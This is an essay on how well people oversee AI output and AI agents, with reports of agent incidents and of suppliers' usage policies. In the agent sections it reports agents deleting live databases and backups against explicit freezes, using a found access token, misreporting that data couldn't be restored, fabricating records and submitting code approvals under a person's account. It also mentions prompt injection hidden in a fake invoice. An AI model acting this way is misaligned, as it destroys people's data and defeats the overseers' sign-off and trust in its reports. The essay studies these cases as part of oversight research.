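Some people hired to judge AI output have used AI to do it. OpenAI uses thousands of contractors to rate and criticize its models' answers. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three of them, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One said it happened "all the time". Mercor, a firm that supplies contractors, confirmed that it removes anyone it catches. Supervisors look for repetitive wording and suspiciously quick work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which are described in their instructions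 as unreliable.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, blames the volume of work. That may be part of it, but the contractor who admitted using AI said, "I felt no joy in the work". Another, who had worked for several AI companies, chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. These few anonymous accounts are weak evidence of how common the behavior is, but they do show how an organization can pay for human review and record it as done when it did not happen.

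### The endoscopists

Even a conscientious reviewer may get worse with time. The most cited evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

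AI may not have caused the six-point fall in three months, alarming as that would be, because the study was observational and other things changed too. The centers' total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. One hint is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies that used AI after its introduction, which is also below the original 28.4%. Lost skill doesn't easily explain why doctors with AI did worse than the same doctors had done without it.

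Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without AI because they had gotten used to on-screen prompts. The difference matters to an employer because attention may return within days of switching the tool off, while lost skill needs retraining. The study is weak evidence for how much AI reduces unaided performance, but it is a good reason to keep measuring that performance.

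The same worry applies to claims handlers and lawyers, but there is even less evidence about them because few offices have a measure like the adenoma detection rate, which hospitals had already been recording for other reasons.

### What helps, and what only looks helpful

Having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation is among the best-supported ways to help them catch errors. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. One group judged each classroom problem before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. The two AI groups got 12 problems, and six of the recommendations contained a plausible error in teaching practice. One described a quiet student as disengaged,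 although her notes and finished work showed otherwise.

On the misleading items, the trainees who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of giving the answer an expert panel considered best. If the other group gave that answer 40% of the time, the trainees who judged first would give it about 56% of the time. They were also much less likely to copy the bad recommendation completely.

On the items with good advice, they did slightly worse, by a margin that chance could explain. If the drop is real, say from 70% right to 66%, judging first would gain 16 points when the advice is wrong and lose four when it is right. It would then improve accuracy overall only if the advice were wrong more than one time in five. Half the advice in Yan's experiment was wrong, but most office software is wrong much less often than one time in five. Judging first may still be worthwhile in a benefits office,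 where someone could lose their home because of a missed error, but it probably isn't worthwhile for all AI output.

Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even experts miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more advanced radiology trainees were also much harder to mislead, but only 20 took part.

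Expertise in a subject is different from training about AI. The Pakistani doctors had taken the 20-hour course and still followed bad advice. Experts are also vulnerable to AI errors just outside their specialty, as Mitchell and colleagues note of experienced programmers working with an agent in an unfamiliar programming language.

A warning attached to each case worked better than a general course. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9.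 The method is cheap enough for an office to copy. However, the light will be green when all the models share a mistake, and a model can spot an error planted by a researcher more easily than one it would have made itself.

Time matters, but there is less evidence for this from studies of people than common sense would suggest. In a trial that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient management but also took longer, and it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the extra time. None of these studies randomly varied the time per case, which is what a manager is most likely to cut.

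The evidence on feedback is also indirect. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. The bad experience may have made them check more, or people who check more may find more fakes.

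Regulators and suppliers like explanations best as a remedy, but explanations have the most disappointing record. In a randomized study of 457 clinicians cited in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and showing clinicians which parts of an image had influenced the AI didn't significantly protect against this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This makes sense if the explanation comes from the same system as the mistake, because the reviewer then has more to read but no independent fact to compare it with.

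Looking things up does not reliably help either. When Recchia and colleagues had people check GPT-4's long answers by doing their own research online, the participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, with 192 people, reading the AI's arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, so it presumably did some harm when the AI was right. A vague feeling of doubt also offers little protection. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

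Lawyers could use software for the tedious work of checking citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could search for the cases. But its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Checking every warning will still take a lawyer less time than checking every citation, but this only works if she doesn't start dismissing the warnings.

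### Half the errors may be enough

Defenders of human review can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a reviewer who misses many errors is worth employing. If a case handler at a housing office catches only half of the AI's wrong scores, half as many families lose benefits by mistake.

Whether that justifies the cost of review depends mostly on how much an error costs. Suppose a handler's time costs €40 an hour, she spends 30 minutes on each score, 4% of scores are wrong, and she catches half of those. The office then spends €20 per review and stops one error in every 50 reviews, which comes to €1,000 for each error stopped. A wrongful eviction costs the family, and probably the city, far more than that. The office shouldn't pay for a 30-minute review just to catch a clumsy sentence in an internal summary.

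The reply also assumes the reviewer introduces few errors of her own. In the dermatology study, human review seems to have introduced more errors than it corrected. Overrides are few, so an office can reduce that risk by having a second person check each one before it takes effect.

Green warned that an office may buy software it would have rejected if nobody were checking the scores. In that case, the reviewed software should be compared with the software or manual process the office would otherwise have used, not with the same software unreviewed. The experiments strengthen Green's objection, because reviewers may catch far fewer errors than the buyer assumed.

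Human review is also poorly suited to correcting bias. A recruiter who corrects a few of an AI system's shortlists doesn't remove its bias, which still affects candidates on the shortlists she doesn't correct. An employer would do better to count the outcomes for each demographic group every month.

### When errors become rare and plausible

Most of these experiments used models that are now out of date and planted far more errors than a good system makes. The results could be too pessimistic, because today's models are wrong less often. They could also be too optimistic, because people who see an obvious mistake early on will be more suspicious of later answers than people who have seen 200 good answers in a row.

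*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports one encouraging result from a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which AI errors were rare. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and the researchers counted 12 of these in which a pathologist did worse by adopting the wrong answer. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108, because some may have been on difficult slides that they would have misread without the AI, and those don't count as harm from the AI.

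The main difference between planted and natural errors is that researchers plant mistakes an expert could recognize, while a strong model's own mistakes tend to occur where the evidence is thin or misleading, which is also where people struggle. Recchia and colleagues found a related problem when they reanalyzed an earlier, more hopeful study of people supervising AI. Its participants seem to have done well largely because they knew things the model didn't, and that advantage shrinks with each new model.

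I expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, but I also expect fewer errors in total. If a system's error rate drops from 10% to 1% and reviewers' catch rate drops from 70% to 30%, the share of outputs with an uncaught error still falls from 3% to 0.7%.

The errors that remain, however, will be the convincing ones, and reviewers told only to "check the output" won't find them. Reviewers still have an advantage when they know something the system was never given. An office could have them focus on those cases and use software to check arithmetic and citations.

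### The records that would settle it

We don't know what share of real errors reviewers catch in ordinary work. The housing office could measure this if, for each application, it recorded the handler's judgment before she saw the software's score, the score itself, and the final decision. A small panel would then redo a random sample of closed cases from the original documents, without seeing any of those records. The sample has to include cases where the handler and the software agreed, because those cases contain the errors that nobody noticed.

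If 4% of scores are wrong, the panel has to redo about 1,250 cases to find 50 wrong scores. At an hour each, that is slightly more than a week's work for all 30 handlers, so it would make sense for several offices to share the work. They would learn how often the software is wrong, how often handlers correct it, and how often handlers change a correct score to a wrong one. If the offices also gave handlers 15 extra minutes on a randomly chosen half of the cases, they would learn how much the extra time improves reviews. Repeating the exercise each year, with some cases decided without a score, would show whether handlers are losing their skill.

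Courts could get an answer sooner, because many filings are public and it is possible to verify whether a citation exists. A clerk's office that checked every citation in a random sample of 1,000 filings would learn how common fake citations are. Comparing those fakes with the ones that opposing parties and judges had already flagged would show how many had gone unnoticed.

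## Can people supervise AI agents?

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, so even a slow reviewer can catch it in time. An AI agent acts on its own output, so it can do harm before anyone reviews its work. Suppose the insurer's office manager asks an agent to tidy the supplier list and tell every supplier about a new invoicing address. The agent might merge duplicate entries, delete old ones, write the message and send it to 600 companies while she is at lunch.

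Errors also build up over a long job. If each of 40 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole job is right only about 67% of the time (0.99 to the power of 40). Wrongly merging two suppliers with similar names at step 5 affects every later step. Side effects, such as a deleted contact or an email to the wrong company, occur where the manager has no particular reason to look.

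An employee who uses an agent also has to oversee it while doing her own work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing an agent before use can't replace her supervision, because developers build agents for tasks that nobody has specified in advance. But the material she would need to follow, including plans, tool choices and exchanges between agents, appears faster than she can read it.

Most of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from software development, where agents are already common. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Programmers can undo most changes to their code and run automatic tests on it, advantages that an office manager lacks. If programmers struggle to supervise agents, other staff probably will too.

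### How 17 experienced developers do it

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They wanted heavy users of agents, and 12 of the 17 worked with agents every day. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. The interviewer asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and the researchers identified four kinds of oversight from the answers.

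Some developers set limits before giving the agent a task. One kept a "deny list" of things it must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions that he called his most important asset. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control whatever they did, partly because they relied on one-off requests instead of standing instructions.

Developers next planned the work with the agent. They had it draft a plan, challenged the plan, and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a large task, because it would make a technical decision in one place and a conflicting one hours later. Developers struggled to judge how much to spell out. One found himself telling the agent to write in Python even though that seemed obvious, while other plans turned out too vague.

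The developers rarely watched an agent live. Most never read its reasoning as it worked, and those who did only skimmed. The developers noticed trouble through rough signs, such as a job that ran unusually long. Stepping in didn't help much. One developer usually had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing the result after the agent finished. One read and approved every line of code that other systems depended on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a throwaway demonstration. Reviewing was slow because the code was unfamiliar and because each correction could change other parts of the program, so they had to read everything again.

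To save time, the developers took four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, diagrams and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One shipped a feature in a programming language he had started using within the past month, and said the lines "looked legit".

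Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems right about the motive, but some shortcuts are better checks than others. Tests check the code itself, and one developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Tests that the agent wrote are weaker evidence, because it may have misunderstood the request in the same way when it wrote the code and the tests. A plan is weaker still, since it only describes what should happen. One developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed, although AI reviewers can miss the same errors.

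The study supports only limited conclusions because 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, all 17 described their own habits, and most worked at companies where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. They also gave agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. The study can't show how often their shortcuts let an error through. Still, the participants didn't supervise agents closely, even though they were experienced and knew that agents make mistakes.

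### When people stop reading the requests

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, so users can develop approval fatigue within a single session. By the fiftieth harmless request, a user may click "approve" before reading it.

The best published figures on how often users approve an agent's requests come from Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. These rates don't prove that users had stopped paying attention, because if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. People seem to engage more with plans, though they may reject one because they would have done the job differently.

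Many users had already stopped answering permission requests. In June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to cover nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Experience changes how people supervise AI agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

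Anthropic's study, as reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste. The increase in interruptions is encouraging if experienced users have learned when to step in, but it could also follow from the settings, because someone who no longer gets approval requests has to interrupt the agent to object. People who had a bad experience early on may also never have reached 750 sessions.

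Anthropic measured attention directly by having a research vendor plant one dangerous command among the requests that each of 1,053 paid testers answered during a coding task. The displayed command was fake, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know on what. They stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have let through, so using both together would have stopped 943.

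The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why they missed 83% at the start. Some may not have recognized the danger, and none had anything to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. A developer might well read more carefully before an agent accesses her own company's customer records. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that interrupts less can do more work. It made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users a week after publishing the study. Even so, real developers could do much better than the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% and still miss most dangerous commands.

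### Four cases from real workplaces

In the best-known case, in July 2025, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to ask before making changes, but it still had the access it needed to change the records.

Lemkin noticed the loss himself. The agent told him the data couldn't be restored, but he tried and it worked. He also said the agent had earlier filled a database with thousands of invented people. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced several controls besides separating test and live databases. They included an easier way to restore a whole project and a mode that lets the agent discuss and plan but not change anything.

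A similar loss in 2026 did more damage. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On April 24, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, published a timeline of the next 30 hours and said that some of his customers can't operate without the software.

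Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed on the blog of the hosting company, Railway, that the agent had found a long-lived access token (a password for programs) on the computer and used it to send Railway an ordinary deletion request. Railway gave people 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. It has since extended the 48-hour window to those requests.

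The agent's reasons are less certain. It wrote that it had broken the rules it was given, and Crane's account relies heavily on that confession. Futurism cautions that such a self-diagnosis isn't wholly reliable. Railway's records can show the token and the deletion request, but not why the agent acted.

Amazon and the press gave different accounts of a December 2025 incident in the company's cloud division. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and recreate part of a system, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have led to the same problem with any tool. The interruption affected one service in one region, and no customers contacted the company about it. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default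 but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

Both accounts can be true, since an agent may have chosen a destructive step that an overly broad permission allowed. Amazon then required review by a colleague for access to live systems, which is the clearest confirmed case of a company adding human sign-off after an incident with an agent.

The fourth case shows how a sign-off rule can fail even when the records show the required approvals. Bashi AI, a financial technology startup, required a second person to approve changes before they entered its shared code. Its technical lead, Adam Manji, later audited his own account and found that a coding agent had submitted all 86 of the account's approvals on his engineers' changes. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) reports that 71 of 263 changes, or 27%, had no other approval. Manji couldn't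 say how many of the 86 decisions were his own because he hadn't recorded which ones he made. He proposes giving agents their own identities and denying them access to the settings that enforce the rule.

Losses outside software are harder to confirm. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show before its premiere (TechRadar, *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*).

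### The senior sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, covers both this report and Amazon's response that no such requirement exists. Amazon also said that none of the outages involved code written by AI. In one, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, yet the same statement calls the cause of that outage "unrelated to AI".

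Internal documents suggest that Amazon tightened its controls. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a senior vice president acknowledged in a note that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems. *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* (The Safety Mag) describes a temporary program covering about 335 such systems. Amazon's case doesn't prove that large companies now require senior sign-off on AI-assisted work.

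The reported rule still has some merit, because a senior engineer who didn't ask for the change has less reason to hurry it through and may know that the wiki is out of date. But agents can produce changes much faster than senior staff can read them, and a senior engineer with 60 approvals a day will get tired. A rule for AI-assisted changes also depends on people admitting that they used AI. Amazon's confirmed requirement avoids that problem because it covers all access to live systems.

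It would also cover failures unrelated to AI. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* cites two large outages in November 2026, at Microsoft and at the US aviation regulator, in which routine changes got past existing safeguards. Nobody has linked either outage to AI, so a run of outages after a company adopts agents is weak evidence that the agents caused them.

### Three causes that need different remedies

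Some failures start with an unclear instruction. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. The agent set out to delete the shared copies on the server, though the user may have meant only those on his own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Agreeing on a plan first helps because the user can see how the agent has interpreted the instruction.

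Excess permissions let mistakes do more damage. The PocketOS agent could use a token with the power to delete live data, and the Amazon engineer's role allowed more access than anyone had intended. Clearer wording would not have removed either permission. Narrower access and a delay before deletion would limit the damage, and they also protect against mistakes by tired employees.

An agent can also depart from clear instructions or misreport what it has done.

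An incident can have more than one cause. At Replit, the agent had an explicit order to change nothing, but it had permission to erase a live database. Companies tend to fix the permissions because that takes only days. This is sensible even if they never find out why the agent acted as it did. It is a problem only if they then record the case as "user error" and stop investigating.

### Approving actions or setting limits

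People who want to keep human approval for each consequential action argue that only the user knows what she meant. Software would have to infer whether "clean up" includes the shared copies, but she can answer in a second. They add that approval comes before any harm, which matters when the harm can't be undone, and that it leaves a named person responsible. The University of Missouri System takes this position in its rules for agents.

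The other side thinks people should set the limits, let the agent work within them and handle exceptions. Its main argument is that frequent approval doesn't work, and Anthropic's experiment is the strongest evidence for this so far. Automatic limits apply equally to the first action and the five-hundredth. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to switch off the checks entirely. If that is common, requiring more approvals could reduce an employer's oversight.

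Automatic checks miss things too. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of auto mode let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic said auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and its August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People who handle only exceptions also face the problem Bainbridge described, because they haven't followed the work leading up to each one.

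The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "consequential" can cover five actions a day or 500. A developer who spends 25 minutes reviewing 100 requests has 15 seconds for each. If she reviewed only five in that time, she would have five minutes for each, which is long enough to open the files and check what the agent is about to delete. Reviewing five seems clearly better if software can pick the right ones. But nobody has shown that people who get few requests read them. Airport screeners are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, and reviewers might likewise miss dangerous requests if they are rare.

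Singapore's government combines the two answers in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The voluntary framework has four parts. An organization first assesses the risks and limits what an agent can access, then makes named people accountable, adds technical controls and testing, and tells users what the agent can do and what they remain responsible for.

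The second part of the framework covers human approval. It recommends that organizations define checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and for unusual behavior. It warns that approvers may fall into automation bias and recommends training them and auditing whether their oversight works. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department, the control Bashi AI lacked. The framework leaves each organization to decide how many checkpoints its staff can handle.

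In "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington define five levels by the user's role. The user can be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who decides only risky or blocked steps, or an observer with a stop button. They treat the level as a design choice, so a very capable agent can still operate at a low level of autonomy.

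One agent may need different levels for different tasks. The office manager could be an observer while it tidies the list and an approver when it sends the message. Bosch and colleagues rate an agent's authority and the organization's oversight on separate five-level scales. This makes it easier to see when a firm has raised an agent's authority without raising its oversight, as can happen when a pilot project goes well.

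It therefore makes more sense to choose an answer for each kind of action than for the agent as a whole:

| Kind of action | What suits it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, searching and drafting in a private workspace | Limits on which data the agent can open | Nothing changes outside the workspace, so approval would waste attention. |
| Editing files that keep earlier versions | Limits, with a review of the finished work | Staff can restore the old version, and one finished document is easier to judge than 50 separate edits. |
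| Frequent small actions, such as the invoice agent's payments under $500 | Limits, with a daily cap | The cap bounds the loss, and a person would soon stop reading the requests. |
| Urgent actions, such as blocking a suspicious login | Limits, with a person checking soon afterward | Waiting for approval could do more harm than a wrong block, which staff can lift. |
| A long job with an ambiguous request | Approval of the plan, then limits | The user can correct a misunderstanding before the agent has acted on it. |
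| Messages to clients or suppliers | Approval, in batches where possible | Nobody can unsend them. |
| Permanent deletion, changes to live systems or to access rights | Approval by someone who didn't assign the task | A mistake may be irreversible and affect everyone. |

Large transfers, like those in the Binance theft, need an automatic cap or delay as well as an approver. If the office manager in the second-to-last row approves 600 emails as one batch, she should first see the recipient list and a few finished messages, since a summary might not show that the company is wrong.

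### What to measure

An employer choosing between the two answers needs to know how many dangerous actions people stop in their own work. It could repeat Anthropic's test with its own developers or claims handlers, who have something to lose if a real command goes wrong. The agent would ask half of them to approve every action and the other half to approve only consequential ones. As in the original test, the planted text would never run.

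If people catch 13.6% of planted actions when requests are frequent and 30% when they are rare, about 100 planted actions in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The employer should run the test for several months, because a new arrangement may hold people's attention only while it is new, and should keep rotation and breaks the same in both groups. It should also count how many harmless actions people refuse.

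Real harm is the better measure, but measuring it takes far more data. If an agent does serious unintended damage in one task in 2,000, and a better oversight arrangement halves that rate, a fair comparison would need roughly 94,000 tasks under each arrangement. Few employers have data on that many tasks, but suppliers do.

Anthropic has made a first attempt to compare manual approval with auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own settings, and developers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make it look worse than it is. A supplier could remove this doubt by randomly assigning settings to customers who agree to it, then having outsiders grade a sample of all sessions,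 including unflagged ones.

For each harmful action, the supplier and the employer should record how long it took someone to notice, who noticed, and how much of the damage was reversible. If agents working within limits make slightly more mistakes, but staff find and undo nearly all of them within the hour, limits would be the better choice for most office work. If the extra mistakes are mostly deletions and payments that nobody can recover, people should keep approving those actions, even if that means giving the agent less to do.

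## Who decides what a purchased AI system may be used for?

An employer can decide which actions an agent may take, but it must also follow the rules of the company that supplies the system. A claims handler at the insurer is bound by both the staff policy and the supplier's usage policy, though she probably hasn't read the supplier's. She answers to her manager if she breaks the staff policy, but if she breaks the supplier's, the whole firm could lose access to the system.

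When the two sets of rules cover the same use, staff can usually comply by following the stricter one. Boston's employees may not evaluate job candidates with generative AI, so obeying the city's rule also keeps them within a supplier's conditions for that use. Complying is harder when good practice conflicts with the supplier's terms. Suppose the insurer's security team wants to hide instructions in a fake invoice to see whether the payment agent follows them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using such instructions (prompt injection) to bypass its safeguards without prior authorization. The team may therefore need the supplier's permission for a test that a careful employer would want to run.

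### What suppliers forbid, and how they enforce it

Both companies ban weapons development, malware, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Few employers need to think about those bans, but others cover things a manager might consider harmless. Neither company lets customers infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and OpenAI also bans classifying people by their personal traits or social behavior. A manager who uses meeting transcripts to rank staff for promotion by how they speak could therefore break the supplier's terms as well as the employer's.

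Suppliers allow some other uses only under extra conditions. Anthropic names eleven areas, including employment, insurance, housing and public benefits, in which a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the system's recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer needs authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to judge it, and a license if the law requires one. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. Internal drafts and summaries are exempt. So are some decisions wholly in the person's favor, such as paying an insurance claim in full, though a reduced payment still needs review.

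OpenAI's shorter rule bans automating high-stakes actions "without human review" in a similar list of areas. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy also requires human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm a person's rights in areas such as employment, insurance and housing.

These conditions sometimes go further than the law. The EU's high-risk category for insurance doesn't cover checks on health claims, but Anthropic's conditions apply when an insurer uses Claude to decide a claim. However, the policy is part of a contract between Anthropic and the insurer, so a claimant generally can't enforce the rule if the insurer skips the required review.

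Anthropic monitors use of its products and may warn customers or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Separate safeguards block some outputs as the model produces them, but the company notes that a block doesn't by itself mean the customer broke a rule. OpenAI also monitors use and lets customers appeal. It once reviewed developers' applications in advance, but in November 2022 it stopped requiring registration and switched to looking for violations afterward.

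Monitoring works much better for some rules than for others. A supplier may be able to detect a request for malware from the text alone, but it can't see whether a recruiter opened the résumés before she rejected the applicants. Compliance with rules that require human review therefore depends largely on customers' honesty, at least until somebody complains.

Both suppliers negotiate exceptions. Anthropic lets security and life-science researchers apply for adjusted safeguards, and it may tailor restrictions in contracts with government customers. OpenAI grants exceptions to some partners case by case and requires its own approval for national security and law enforcement uses. An insurer with 300 staff will mostly have to accept the published policy as written.

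### Ranking 400 applicants

Suppose the insurer receives 400 applications for a claims job and has a model rank them to fill ten interviews.

If the firm uses Claude, someone qualified to judge claims handlers must review the ranking before the firm acts on it. The firm must also tell all 400 applicants that it used AI, including the ten it invites, because the exemption for favorable decisions doesn't cover jobs. If it uses an OpenAI model, a person must review the decisions, but the usage policy doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or impose a general duty to inform applicants. Google's wording concerns harmful decisions, so arguably only the rejections need supervision, though these make up 390 of the 400 decisions.

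An employer that followed Oxide's rule, under which a person still reads every application, would meet all three suppliers' requirements for human review. It would also have to notify applicants if it used Claude.

None of the three policies sets a minimum time per application. A recruiter who glances at the top ten names could say she had reviewed the ranking, and Anthropic would have to argue that she hadn't done so "meaningfully". The suppliers' conditions usefully make someone responsible for the choice. But even a careful reviewer may miss a biased ranking, so the employer still has to count outcomes by group.

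### Rules that change in a month

An employer that checked the terms last year may be relying on outdated ones. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of 2025 limited the high-risk conditions to output that reaches consumers, so a candidate ranking that only a recruiter saw arguably fell outside them. The current policy covers anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* announced the new text on October 8, and it took effect on November 12, so employers had 35 days to find a qualified reviewer and write a notice. OpenAI announced its own revision 30 days before it took effect.

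Anthropic's rule against abusing its models got the most attention of any change, but it matters least to employers. *Anthropic says you can't be mean to Claude. It's not about feelings* (Gold, 2026), published by CNN on November 1, reported that Anthropic had banned abusive behavior toward its models and could, in extreme cases, bar users permanently. CNN quoted the rule correctly, but the rule is narrower than the headline. It covers "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty, and a spokesperson told CNN that it doesn't apply to frustration, blunt feedback, testing or research. The main sanction is still that Claude ends the conversation. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the company limits the ban to repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". The rule had not taken effect when CNN published its article.

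The second half of CNN's headline is also doubtful. Experts gave Gold other reasons for the rule, such as the effect of a user's tone on the model's output, though evidence for that effect is mixed. But the same article reports that Anthropic regards the ban as an easy precaution in case its models can experience something like pain. The insurer won't lose its account because an employee swears at Claude over a lost spreadsheet.

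### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

An insurer that dislikes a supplier's terms can complain or buy elsewhere. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had other ways to apply pressure.

SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) traces the dispute to fall 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on an internal platform called GenAI.mil and objected to Anthropic's terms. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later appeals court opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person's decision.

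These exclusions were narrow. Anthropic's published policy bans software for weapons targeting, yet the military relied on Claude to identify and rank targets in Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). A negotiated government contract can evidently differ greatly from the policy that binds everyone else.

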